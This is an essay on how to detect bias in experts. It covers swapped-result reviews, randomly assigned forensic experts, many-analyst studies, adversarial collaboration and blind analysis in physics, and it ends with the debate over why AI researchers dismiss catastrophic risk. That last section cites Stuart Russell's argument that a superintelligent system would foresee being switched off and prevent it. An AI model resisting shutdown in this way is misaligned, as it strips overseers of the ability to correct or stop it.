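Researchers sometimes raise the same objection to evidence on both sides but draw different conclusions from it. Honeycutt and Jussim (2023), who argue that left-wing bias distorts social science, criticised a study that had found no difference in how well left- and right-leaning findings hold up. Their main complaint was that at most 24 of its 194 findings had any political lean. Their earlier paper, *A Model of Political Bias in Social Science Research* (2020), cited a survey in which half of the conservative members of a psychology society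 reported subtle exclusion. They warned that this sample was also small, but kept the conclusion because other surveys supported it. That may be a good enough reason, and readers can check it. They also thought the conclusion of the study they criticised was probably true, which counts in their favour.

The hardest step is choosing the equivalent evidence, because a reader who already suspects the expert can always find a comparison that makes her look bad. It helps to have someone else choose the comparison and to apply the same procedure to her critics. An objection may also be missing because the journalist asked her about only one study or an editor cut half of her answer, so her longer pieces, reviews and lectures are better material than a quotation. If the mismatch remains, she may have a strong prior or be worried about the harm of a mistake. Either could justify asking for more evidence,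 but not complaining about a fault on one side and ignoring it on the other.

### What wording can reveal

Readers often look for bias in an expert's choice of words, which is easier than comparing the expert's objections to each side but less reliable. Comments from Mahoney's reviewers varied widely, even among people who had read the same version. One who saw the welcome result called it "a very fine study", while one who saw the unwelcome result wrote that there were so many problems it was hard to know where to begin. But another reviewer of the unwelcome version was willing to accept it as an exploratory study if the authors discussed other explanations.

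Koehler's participants also wrote comments, most of which were negative regardless of the experiment's quality. The sceptics' comments were gentler about the well-designed experiments than about the poor ones, even though their numerical ratings had depended heavily on the result. Ersby finds this odd and suggests that the sceptics couldn't justify their low marks in detail. If so, an expert's written criticisms can look fair even when her overall verdict is unfair.

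"There is no evidence" can mean either that researchers looked and found nothing or that nobody has looked. Suppose a search would find signs of harm 90% of the time if the harm were real, and never if it were not. Finding nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.1, which is strong evidence against harm. If nobody has searched, the ratio is 1, which is no evidence either way. An expert who blurs the two may just be careless, but it is more suspicious if she says "no evidence" about the hypothesis she dislikes and "not yet studied" about gaps in the case for her own.

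Attacks on motives are an even weaker sign. People who are right get exasperated too, and sometimes the motive is real and relevant, as with the interest Peter Daszak left undisclosed in the *Lancet* statement. It matters more whether the expert also answers the argument. If she says only that her opponents are cranks or are selling books, she has told readers nothing about the hypothesis.

Honeycutt and Jussim describe three other signs. The first is spin, which they describe as stressing features of a study that sound more impressive than the evidence that tests its hypothesis. The summary of the study they criticised mentioned 194 repeated experiments and more than a million participants, but not how few of the findings were political. Researchers who want attention often use spin like this, so it is weak evidence of loyalty. The second is premature foreclosure, their term for a field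 wrongly treating a question as settled, which discourages further work on it. One of their examples is the belief, which they say prevailed in social psychology for decades, that conservatives are more biased than liberals. The third is a possibility that nobody raises. They saw progress in a 2019 conference debate on whether conservatives are more biased than liberals or equally biased, but pointed out that it ignored the possibility that liberals are more biased. Such an omission is easy to miss because there is no bad argument to object to. It is a reason to ask whether liberals are more biased, but not to expect a particular answer.

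Software can count insults, hedges and expressions of certainty much faster than a reader can, but the count has all the weaknesses of any other measure of tone. A language model could attempt the harder task of matching objections across an expert's writings. A fair test would be to give it the reviews from a swapped-result experiment, remove every mention of the result, and ask it to identify from the criticisms which result each reviewer had read. Its verdict on a commentary should also stay the same when the names of the two sides are swapped, since a model can be biased too.

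## What analysts with different loyalties find in the same evidence

A swapped-result experiment changes the evidence while the reviewers' loyalties stay the same. Researchers can also give the same evidence to people with different loyalties. If the two sides reach different conclusions, the evidence can't explain the difference. Loyalty may not explain it either, because people on opposite sides of a dispute often differ in training, experience and prior beliefs. How much the comparison shows about the effect of loyalty depends on how people came to be on each side.

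### Loyalty assigned at random

The cleanest method is to assign experts to sides at random. Daniel Murrie and colleagues did this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013) with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who advise courts on questions such as how dangerous an offender is. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the researchers offered free training in two risk assessment tools to experts who agreed to return a few weeks later and score case files for $100 each. A lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and spent 15 minutes presenting that side's point of view. There was no lawsuit. All the experts scored the same files from old cases, and only four guessed the truth.

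On one of the tools, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), the expert judges traits such as superficial charm and gives a total from 0 to 40. The other, the Static-99R, relies mostly on facts in the offender's record, such as his age and previous convictions. On the PCL-R, experts who thought they were working for the prosecution scored each of the three main offenders about three points higher, on average, than those who thought they were working for the defence. In ordinary research, two experts scoring the same person come within two points of each other 92% of the time. When Murrie and colleagues compared every possible pair of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of pairs. Normal scoring error would produce such a gap less than 3% of the time.

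The largest effect size (*d*) was 0.85, meaning that the two groups' averages were 0.85 standard deviations apart. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would score that offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, rather than the 50% expected without bias. That is a large bias for a court to tolerate, but it would be hard to detect in any one expert. Murrie told the Association for Psychological Science that not everyone in the study had shown it.

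Loyalty had less effect on Static-99R scores. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a blog post about the experiment, the two sides' scores differed significantly in only one of four cases. Counting convictions, as the Static-99R requires, leaves an expert less discretion than judging whether someone is charming.

Chance decided which side each expert worked for, so the experts' existing opinions can't explain the gap, though they might in real trials. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, surveyed 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty. Eighteen would take death penalty cases for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution. Their average support for the death penalty was 2.0 on a nine-point scale, against 3.3 among the 140 who would work for anyone. Nobody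 would work only for the prosecution. A gap between opposing experts in court could therefore exist before any lawyer has hired them.

The experiment doesn't identify which part of being hired caused the bias. It could have been the fee, the feeling of being on a team, or hearing one side's argument. It also had no neutral group, so we can't tell whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both. When the researchers sent the experts the results and asked who was most vulnerable to such bias, they tended to name people unlike themselves. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and older experts suspected younger ones.

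Later experiments have had mixed results. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) asked 159 German psychologists and psychology students to assess an ambiguous allegation of child sexual abuse. Participants were told at random that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. On a scale from 0 to 100, those working for the defence rated the allegation's credibility at about 20, compared with 27 for the victim's lawyer and 28 for the court. These differences just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.060). The participants' choice of the most important evidence also depended on who had hired them, and this result just reached significance (*p* = 0.047). Both effects were small and almost the same size, so the results don't show that loyalty affected what participants noticed but not what they concluded.

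Half of the participants also had to list the rival hypotheses in a table and mark whether each piece of evidence fitted each one. This made no significant difference, so an expert who sets out her reasoning in a table may still be biased. Otzipka and Volbert also describe two earlier sets of experiments that used the same letters from fictitious lawyers. The letters swayed participants in only one of the two sets.

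### Therapists who test their own therapies

Researchers' loyalties aren't assigned at random, and most evidence about them is correlational. The best-known example is the allegiance effect in psychotherapy trials, where the treatment the researchers favour tends to do better. In 1999 Lester Luborsky and colleagues examined 29 comparisons of treatments and found a correlation of 0.85 between the researchers' preferences and the results. That figure now looks unusually high, because when Thomas Munder and colleagues reviewed 30 meta-analyses in 2013, the average correlation was about 0.26.

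A correlation like this could arise without any bias. If one therapy really works better, sensible researchers will come to prefer it, and their trials will keep showing that it works. In 2012, Munder and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by looking only at treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder that seem about equally effective. Allegiance still explained about 12% of the variation in results across 29 comparisons. This is evidence of bias, provided the treatments really are equally effective.

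Loyalty can bias how researchers run a trial, even if they interpret its data fairly. Someone who has developed a therapy may train its therapists carefully and assign the rival treatment to therapists who don't believe in it. The developer could then report the patients' outcomes accurately, but the comparison would still be unfair.

Studies by the developers of risk assessment tools show a similar pattern. *Is There an Allegiance Effect for Assessment Instruments?* (2008) compared studies of three such tools, including the Static-99. The correlation between risk scores and reoffending was 0.37 in studies by a tool's developers and 0.28 in studies by independent researchers. The developers may have been biased, or better at using their own tool. Even if they were better at it, the lower figure is more useful to a court, because its experts will seldom be the tool's developers.

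### Seventy-one teams and one question about immigration

In a many-analyst study, researchers bring their own convictions to the same evidence. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed one such study, which Nate Breznau had organised with two other social scientists. Its 158 researchers, working in 71 teams, examined whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. Each team first reproduced a published analysis that had found no effect, then extended the analysis as it thought best, using surveys that asked whether governments should provide jobs, health care, housing and so on. The teams submitted 1,253 statistical models.

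Before seeing the data, the researchers had said how their country's immigration laws should change, on a scale from 0 (tougher) to 6 (more relaxed). Nearly half chose 5 or 6, while only 7.7% chose 1 or 2 and nobody chose 0. George Borjas and Breznau called a team pro-immigration if more than half of its members had answered 5 or 6. Because so few researchers opposed immigration, Borjas and Breznau generally called a team anti-immigration if even one member had answered 1 or 2.

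Each model produced an estimate of how support for social programmes changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. An estimate of −0.02, for example, means support falls by two percentage points.

| | Anti-immigration teams | Moderate teams | Pro-immigration teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 9 | 31 | 31 |
| Models | 134 | 544 | 575 |
| Average estimate | −0.019 | −0.008 | +0.014 |
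| Share of estimates that were large, negative and significant | 11.9% | 8.6% | 2.8% |
| Share that were large, positive and significant | 3.7% | 5.0% | 5.9% |

The averages differ in the direction that bias would produce, but the two extremes are only 0.033 apart. Borjas and Breznau then gave every team equal weight and adjusted for its size, statistical skill, experience with the topic and members' academic disciplines. The gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was then 0.085, with a standard error of 0.031. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.15, so the gap could be modest or very large.

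Borjas and Breznau attribute most of the gap to the way the teams built their models. They picked out five decisions:

- whether to combine the questions about different programmes into one index
- whether to measure immigration by the number of immigrants in a country or by the yearly flow
- whether to use a technique that allows for differences between countries and years
- whether to include every available country
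- whether to include the 2016 survey

The teams used 58 combinations of these choices. Borjas and Breznau calculated an expected result for each combination by averaging all the estimates that used it. Anti-immigration teams chose combinations with lower expected results, and the gap was 0.058. Borjas and Breznau therefore attribute 68% of the difference to model choice (0.058 divided by 0.085).

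That percentage is probably too high. If only one team used a particular combination, its expected result is that team's own average, so the calculation attributes the team's whole result to the five choices, whatever caused it. If every team had used a unique combination, the choices would have "explained" 100% of the gap even if they had no effect. The data also don't show which models the teams tried and abandoned, so a researcher who ran thirty models and kept those whose results they liked would look the same as one who sincerely preferred a certain method from the start.

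The organisers had also asked the researchers whether they *expected* immigration to reduce support for the welfare state. Their answers were almost unrelated to their views on immigration law (a correlation of −0.08) and didn't predict their estimates. If the effect is real, then, it came from what the researchers wanted (motivated reasoning) rather than what they already believed (confirmation bias). But it isn't obvious which answer they would have wanted. In a comment under the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, a reader pointed out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they hope it will weaken support for welfare.

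Other participants had also rated the teams' models without knowing which team had built them or what results they produced. Moderate teams' models scored highest, 0.35 standard deviations above the average, while anti-immigration teams' models scored 0.03 above and pro-immigration teams' 0.33 below. Borjas and Breznau suggest that strong views may reduce the quality of research, but grant that the reviewers may simply have preferred conventional models, which are not always closer to the truth.

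### The argument over four teams

Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reproduced the published numbers but concluded that they were a statistical artefact. They objected that Borjas and Breznau had coded the disciplines in a way that effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and had constructed the outcome and weighted the estimates differently from the original study. Auspurg and Brüderl reported that correcting the coding, or going back to the original outcome and weights, made the effect statistically insignificant.

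Adjusting for discipline can drop a team from the comparison without anyone deleting it. The model gives each category of team its own correction, so it compares sociologists with sociologists and political scientists with political scientists. Borjas and Breznau used narrow categories for teams that mixed disciplines. If a category contains only one team, there is nothing to compare that team with. The correction then absorbs the team's average result completely, so the team has no influence on the estimated effect of ideology, although its models still count towards the 1,253.

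The adjustment for discipline also matters because, as the blog post explains, the link between ideology and results becomes clear only once the model includes discipline. Statisticians call this suppression, and an invented example shows how it can happen.

| Invented example | Pro-immigration teams | Anti-immigration teams | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sociology | 8 teams, average 0.00 | 2 teams, average −0.04 | 0.04 |
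| Political science | 2 teams, average 0.06 | 8 teams, average 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Both together | 0.012 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

In this example, pro-immigration teams report estimates 0.04 higher within each discipline. But most of them are sociologists, whose methods give lower estimates, so the gap almost vanishes when we pool the disciplines. Adjusting for discipline here reveals a real effect. It can also create a false one if the analyst can define disciplines in many ways and happens on one that produces a gap by chance. Auspurg and Brüderl complain that Borjas and Breznau never explained why discipline should hide the effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau did say that disciplines teach different methods and may also shape political views, which is a general reason to adjust for discipline but doesn't predict that adjusting would widen the gap.

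Borjas and Breznau's own *Supplementary Materials for Ideological bias in the production of research findings* show how much the result depends on this step. With no adjustments, the gap between pro- and anti-immigration teams was 0.05 with a standard error of 0.03, which could easily be chance. When Borjas and Breznau used each team's average attitude instead of sorting teams into types, the unadjusted effect was about zero. They also tried two other ways of coding disciplines. A separate category for each of the 28 combinations of disciplines gave a gap of 0.080, but probably left even more teams alone in their categories, so it doesn't answer the objection. Using only the lead author's discipline gave 0.068, which is a better answer because it uses far fewer categories.

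Leaving a variable out of a model can also be right. The organisers of the original study, including Breznau, had reported that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results, but they had adjusted for the models the teams chose. If ideology affects results by influencing which model a team chooses, comparing only teams with the same model removes that effect. Borjas and Breznau are right about this, and Breznau deserves credit for publicly revising his own conclusion. But their point shows only that the original analysis could have missed an effect, not that there was one.

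Both sides then counted how often different versions of their analysis produced a significant effect. Borjas and Breznau found one in 88% of 883 versions, using a lenient threshold of *p* < 0.10. Auspurg and Brüderl found a significant positive effect in only three of 84 versions, all of which kept the disputed choices. These counts are compatible, because each side chose which versions to run. The hundreds of analyses also aren't independent evidence, because they all use the same 71 teams. A reader can ignore both counts and check whether the result holds under the few choices that someone would have defended before seeing the data.

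Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the comment required a correction. They had a point about the word "error", because their supplement describes the categories, which shows that the coding was a decision. But the result is still fragile, because it depends on four of the 71 teams.

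In a June 2026 preprint of the reply, Breznau and Borjas (2026) also accused their critics of bias. They wrote that Auspurg and Brüderl had published checks of more than ten studies and found fault with every one. This record is weak evidence of bias, because people who check other people's work usually pick studies that look doubtful and have less reason to publish when they find nothing wrong. The record would be remarkable if the studies were a random sample. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science* describes checks of 110 articles in which 72% of significant estimates held up. If each study had a 72% chance of holding up, ten failures in a row would happen about three times in a million. The record has no bearing on whether the four teams dropped out.

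Nobody disputes that competent researchers with the same data got very different answers. A tenth of their estimates were below −0.071 and another tenth were above 0.052. The gap in the teams' average estimates is too fragile to rely on. The most durable sign of bias is that pro-immigration teams reported a smaller share of large negative results than the other teams. With each team weighted equally, the difference was 12 percentage points with a standard error of 4, and it appeared without adjusting for discipline. Pro-immigration teams didn't report more large positive results, so they may have stopped at an initial null result more often than they searched for a result they favored.

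Even that finding needs to be tested on new data. According to PsyPost's *158 scientists used the same data but their politics predicted the results*, Borjas first noticed the correlation while looking through the public data, and data that suggested a hypothesis will nearly always seem to support it. With only nine anti-immigration teams, the analysis could hardly be more than exploratory, and Borjas and Breznau themselves describe it that way.

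### Adversarial collaboration and two theories of consciousness

Borjas, Breznau and their critics all made their choices after the results were available. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents design the test together and agree beforehand which results would count for or against each side. Heterodox Academy saw the immigration study as a reason to do more research this way. In one of the most ambitious examples so far, the Cogitate Consortium tested two neuroscientific theories of consciousness against each other and published the results in *Nature* in April 2025.

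Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed, identifies consciousness with a kind of causal structure. Under this theory, a system is conscious to the degree that its parts together affect the system in ways they don't separately. Its supporters expect to find this structure mainly at the back of the brain. According to global neuronal workspace theory, which Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, we become conscious of something when a network broadcasts it widely across the brain. This theory gives the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, a central role in the network.

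Supporters of both theories worked with researchers committed to neither. Together they registered the predictions and methods in advance, and laboratories without a stake in either theory collected the data. The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes, each shown for between half a second and one and a half seconds. The researchers recorded the participants' brain activity with scanners, magnetic sensors or, in patients with epilepsy, electrodes that surgeons had already implanted.

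| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | At the back | In the prefrontal cortex too | The back carried the details. Frontal areas carried the type of image, but little about which way it faced |
| How long does the activity last? | As long as the image is visible | A burst when the image appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back lasted as long as the image. The prefrontal cortex generally showed no second burst |
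| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, for as long as the image lasts | Frontal and visual areas, briefly | No lasting synchrony at the back, and some brief synchrony between frontal and visual areas |

Some of each theory's predictions were correct, but at least one that its supporters had agreed was important failed. The missing synchrony was a problem for integrated information theory because connections between areas are central to it. The missing second burst was just as much a problem for the workspace theory, which predicts that the brain will broadcast the change when an image disappears.

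Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of integrated information theory emphasised the two predictions that had done well, and suggested that too few electrodes had been in the right places to detect the synchrony. Supporters of the workspace theory emphasised the early frontal activity, and suggested that participants may have paid little attention to the moment when an image vanished. They also objected that every image was clearly visible, so the experiment never compared conscious with unconscious perception. This is a serious limitation, but they had helped to plan the experiment, and the objection would have been more persuasive if they had insisted on it then.

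These explanations may be correct, but because the predictions were registered, everyone can see that the explanations came after the results. A reader with no stake in the question can lower her confidence in both theories, whatever their supporters do.

The collaboration also failed to prevent a public dispute. The team announced its first results at a conference in June 2023, and some news reports presented integrated information theory as the winner. That September, 124 researchers signed an open letter calling the theory pseudoscience. They argued that the experiment had tested only claims about where brain activity occurs, which other theories could share, and not the theory's central claim that consciousness is integrated information. They also objected to some of the theory's implications, including that certain inactive electronic circuits would be conscious.

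The complaint about the test was largely fair, because a theory can correctly predict activity at the back of the brain and still be wrong about what consciousness is. That justifies calling the theory untested, but "pseudoscience" is a much stronger charge. The philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks the theory has many problems, called the label disproportionate. Some of the letter's leading authors, including Hakwan Lau and Joseph LeDoux, had developed competing theories and so had a stake in the outcome, as did Tononi and his colleagues. In March 2025, *Nature Neuroscience* published a revised version of the letter alongside a reply from Tononi's group, and the two sides were no closer to agreement.

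### Which test to ask for

Readers can seldom commission these studies, but they can ask whether one exists and whether it suits the dispute. Randomly assigning experts to a side is the right test when they write reports for a client, as in court cases, safety reviews and consultancy. It isn't very expensive. Murrie and colleagues spent at most about $43,000 on fees for their 108 experts, plus the cost of the training. But it requires deception, which soon stops working in a small profession. Marcus Boccaccini, one of the researchers, told Pacific Standard that nobody would believe the team again, even if its next study involved no deception. The loyalty it creates is also only minutes old, and experimenters can't randomly assign the kind that a virologist may develop over thirty years in the field.

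When a client hires experts, an intermediary can also remove the temptation to favour the client by not telling the experts who it is. RAND (2015) examined this for the US Department of Justice. The method works only if the questions and documents don't reveal who the client is.

A many-analyst study suits disputes in which the data are public and the answer depends on the analysis, such as whether a policy raised unemployment. It takes a lot of skilled labour, and it can reveal bias only if enough analysts from each side take part. If 31 anti-immigration teams had joined the immigration study instead of nine, the margin of error on the gap would have been about a third smaller. In a field where almost everyone shares the same loyalty, the organisers would have to recruit analysts from outside the field. Even if it doesn't measure anyone's loyalty, such a study shows how much a single team's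 result might have changed under other reasonable analytic choices.

Adversarial collaboration is worth asking for when two camps have argued for years and each accuses the other of explaining away its failures. It is the slowest of the three. The consciousness researchers began planning in 2018, seven years before *Nature* published their results. It needs opponents who are willing to work together and theories that make different predictions about something measurable.

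A small version can take much less work. Borjas, Breznau, Auspurg and Brüderl could agree today on how to code disciplines and weight the estimates, then apply those rules to a new set of teams. Supporters of rival views on the origin of COVID-19 could write down what they expect the Wuhan institute's unpublished records to contain. If a supporter of the laboratory hypothesis gave an 80% chance that the records include a much closer relative of SARS-CoV-2 than any known virus, and a supporter of the market hypothesis gave 5%, finding one would favour the first forecast over the second by a factor of 16. Finding none in complete records would favour the second by a factor of nearly 5. The two forecasts would take an afternoon to write down, but would be useful only if China released the records.

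## Which way past errors ran

After an event, a reader can check whether an expert's forecast was too high or too low, and by how much. Ordinary mistakes and bad luck cause errors in both directions, whereas a bias that experts share pushes most of their forecasts the same way.

Two averages help tell these patterns apart. The mean signed error keeps the plus and minus signs, so errors in opposite directions cancel. The mean absolute error measures only the size of the errors. Suppose a hospital's surgeons predict what percentage of patients will have complications after each of five operations. Subtracting the actual rates from their predictions gives errors of −8, −5, −6, +1 and −4 percentage points.

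$$\text{mean signed error} = \frac{-8-5-6+1-4}{5} = -4.4$$

$$\text{mean absolute error} = \frac{8+5+6+1+4}{5} = 4.8$$

If the surgeons had erred equally in both directions, the signed average would be close to zero, however large the errors. Here it is almost as large as the absolute average, because four of the five predictions were too low. People protecting their reputation would err this way, but so might others. A split this uneven could also be chance, since at least four of five coin tosses land on the same side 37.5% of the time. The five errors may also share one cause, such as an infection that spread through the hospital that year.

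Comparing the surgeons with people who have no stake helps with the second problem. Suppose statisticians saw the same records but had no operations to defend. If their mean signed error was −4.0, only 0.4 points from the surgeons', something misled both groups. If it was +0.2, the surgeons' stake is a more likely explanation for their error.

The test works best when a machine records the right answer. In 1978 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal reviewed 21 studies in which both people and machines had recorded participants' responses, about 140,000 observations in all. Jeng, in *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, reports that about two-thirds of the human recording errors favoured the observer's hypothesis, whereas unbiased errors would have favoured it half the time. By contrast, the psychologists who changed their minds too little after replications did so in both directions,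 which is hard to explain by loyalty.

### The speed of light in 1941

Physical constants are useful for this test because later measurements are precise enough to serve as the right answer. In the late 1920s physicists were using many inconsistent values for the same constants, and the physicist Raymond Birge set out to recommend one value for each. Bokulich and Bocchi, in *Kuhn's '5th Law of Thermodynamics'*, describe how he searched the literature, reprocessed other people's raw data and decided which results to average and which to discard.

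In 1941, Birge put the speed of light at 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is 299,792.458, so he was too low by 16.5, about four times his stated uncertainty. The measurements below, collected in *Escape from Zanzibar* (Isaac, 2022), show how this happened.

| Measurement | Result (km/s) | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 ± 6 | −18.5 |
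| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 ± 15 | −21.5 |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 ± 10 | −21.5 |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 ± 14 | −16.5 |
| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 ± 9 | +0.5 |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 ± 2 | +3.5 |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 ± 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 ± 0.25 | +0.2 |

The four results for the speed of light up to 1941 were all too low, by an average of 19.5 km/s. The four later results missed by about 1 km/s on average. Albert Michelson's 1927 measurement of 299,796 km/s was only 3.5 km/s too high, so physicists had moved away from the right answer.

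In 1957, Birge noted that eight results from this period, obtained by six investigators with four different methods, had agreed with one another twice as well as their error bars implied. He thought this happened because a precise experiment at first gives results far from the accepted value, so the investigator looks for sources of error until the result is close to it. "Then he stops!" Each correction may be legitimate, but errors that happen to produce the accepted value go unnoticed.

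The correction came partly from people who needed the speed of light for other work. During the Second World War, British engineers who guided bombers by radar found that Birge's value gave slightly wrong distances. Carl Aslakson met the same problem when surveying with an American radar system. After checking his equipment and calculations, he used known distances to calculate a new value for the speed of light.

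*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, reprinted from 1986) examined many such cases. According to Jeng's summary, measurements of the speed of light cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. The error bars were also too narrow for all but one of the other constants examined. Robert Millikan's 1912 value for the charge of the electron, for example, was wrong by three standard deviations because he relied on a faulty figure for the viscosity of air.

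The exception was the ratio between the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, as defined in theory and the ohm as the US National Bureau of Standards maintained it. Everyone knew that the ratio ought to be 1. Given the error bars, results as close to 1 as these had only a 1 in 200 chance of happening. A bias towards the right answer shows up as too little scatter, but the test would not detect it because the mean signed error stays near zero.

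### Did expectation cause the clustering?

The cosmologist Jim Peebles, in *The physicists philosophy of physics* (2024), attributes the speed-of-light pattern largely to peer pressure, which made physicists reluctant to present results that contradicted what they thought they knew. That is conformity rather than defence of the field, and it can produce a strong shared error even when the stakes are small, as they were here, since no laboratory would have closed if light had turned out to be 16 km/s faster.

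Klein and Roodman, in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, looked for the same pattern in measurements of four quantities in particle physics, such as the lifetime of the neutron. They calculated how far each result was from the published average at the time and from the 2004 average. They then divided each distance by the result's error bar, squared it, and added up the squares. Random scatter around the right value should give a total of roughly 83. The total was 131 around the earlier averages and 250 around the 2004 ones, so the results were closer to what the experimenters had read than to the best later estimates. Klein and Roodman don't regard this as proof of bias, because experiments that shared a technique with an unnoticed flaw would also have agreed with each other and been wrong.

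Narrow error bars are even weaker evidence of it. In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) compared pairs of measurements of the same quantity, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. If scientists had judged their uncertainties correctly and errors followed a bell curve, only about 5% of pairs would have differed by more than two combined error bars.

| Type of measurement | Pairs differing by more than two error bars |
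|---|---|
| Particle physics | 16% |
| Medical research | 18% |
| Physical constants | 22% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% |

The last row is a comparison group of studies in which several laboratories measured the same object without knowing the expected value or one another's results. These laboratories were more overconfident than the physicists, which suggests that scientists underestimate their errors for reasons unrelated to what they hope or expect to find. Knowing the expected answer may also have pulled the physicists' results together and made their error bars look better than they were. The comparison can't show whether it did, because the laboratories were often measuring harder things, such as genetic contamination in food.

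### How physicists hide the answer from themselves

Hiding the result from experimenters prevents them from stopping their analysis when the answer looks right. Frank Dunnington did this in 1932 when measuring the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The calculation depended on an angle in his apparatus, which he asked his machinist to make close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He did not learn the true angle until he had finished the rest of the analysis.

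Physicists now call this blind analysis. The muon experiment at Fermilab, near Chicago, used an elaborate version. Muons are heavier, short-lived relatives of the electron, and the experiment measured how fast their magnetic axes wobble in a magnetic field. Its physicists proceeded in four steps:

1. Fermilab physicists outside the collaboration set the clock that timed the data to a secret rate. *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) gives the range as 39.997 to 39.999 megahertz, instead of the nominal 40. That range is about 400 times as wide as the uncertainty in the final result, so nobody could tell whether the answer would agree with earlier ones.
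2. Each analysis group added its own secret offset, which prevented the groups from steering towards each other's results.
3. When the groups had finished and other physicists had reviewed their work, they all switched to one common secret offset and compared results. According to *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (2025), this exposed minor problems in two of the seven analyses, and fixing them changed the results by a few parts per billion.
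4. Only then did they learn the true clock rate. In the 2021 round, Isaac reports, they had already decided to publish.

In a blind analysis, whoever knows the hidden value must stay out of the analysis. *Precision measurements of muonium and muonic helium hyperfine structure at J-PARC* (2025) describes a Japanese experiment in which a program added an encrypted offset to the microwave frequency. Neither the person who wrote the program nor the one who kept the password was allowed to analyse the data. When a trial run ended in May 2023, the team unlocked the offset, which was −1,926 hertz.

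Hiding the answer from researchers while they analyse their data can change the result. William Fairbank's group measured electric charges on small niobium spheres and got −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 times the charge of an electron. These were close to the multiples of a third that free quarks would produce, but other laboratories found no free quarks. Critics suggested that the group's complicated calculations had drifted towards the expected answer. The group then added a random number to the raw data and recalculated without knowing what it was. The new charges were +0.189 and +0.253, which didn't fit quarks or any other major theory.

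The bias in each decision can be very small. Klein and Roodman describe a search that starts with 2,500 events and applies ten filters, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. If the physicists choose each filter while looking at the result, and each keeps 1% too many events where they hope to see a signal, the excess adds up to an apparent signal of about three standard deviations.

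Blind analysis removes only this kind of bias. If all the instruments of the 1930s had shared a flaw, hiding the answer would have left the flaw in place. Hiding data can also hide a discovery. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team concentrated on suppressing background noise in its search for a decay, because an earlier experiment had suggested that the decay was very rare. The signal was much larger than expected, and they could have seen it on the first day. Physicists can reduce this risk by hiding only the final number or by leaving part of the data open.

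Other sciences have been slower to adopt blinding. In *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences*, Holman, Head and colleagues (2015) found that blinding was uncommon in those fields and that unblinded studies tended to report larger effects.

A commentator can't work blind in this way, but a dated forecast has some of the same benefits. An expert who writes down a number before the outcome can't keep adjusting it until it looks right, and readers can later compute the signed error. Such forecasts now exist for the fierce argument about the motives of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers.

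### Why do AI researchers dismiss the danger?

Some scientists think AI systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. This hypothesis is unwelcome to AI researchers because, if true, it would mean their work is dangerous and invite regulation. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell complained that his colleagues had mostly responded with denial. He had heard some argue that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world.

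Russell singles out a report from AI100, a long-term study based at Stanford, for saying that superhuman robots were not on the horizon and probably not even possible. Because the report gave no arguments for this, he suspected tribalism, "the instinct to circle the wagons" against perceived attacks on AI. But he also found it odd that anyone would defend AI by saying it will never succeed. Loyalty to a field could just as easily lead researchers to promise too much, as people do when applying for grants, so the direction of an error can't show whether loyalty caused it.

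Russell had a stake too, since he directs a research centre devoted to keeping AI under human control. But he didn't rely on the charge of tribalism. For example, he answered the claim that people can always switch a machine off by pointing out that a superintelligent system would have foreseen this and taken steps to prevent it. Readers can judge that argument without deciding what motivates anyone.

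In *Facing AI extinction* (2023), David Krueger, who had spent ten years in the field, thought the main reasons for the dismissal were instead "cultural and historical". By 2012, after several waves of excitement had come to nothing, most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded and had turned to narrower tasks such as self-driving cars. When outsiders raised the question again, researchers took it for science fiction. On this account, a habit of thought that had once been sensible could have led researchers to dismiss the question even if they had no wish to protect the field. Tribalism would lead to the same error, so the direction of researchers' errors can't distinguish the two explanations.

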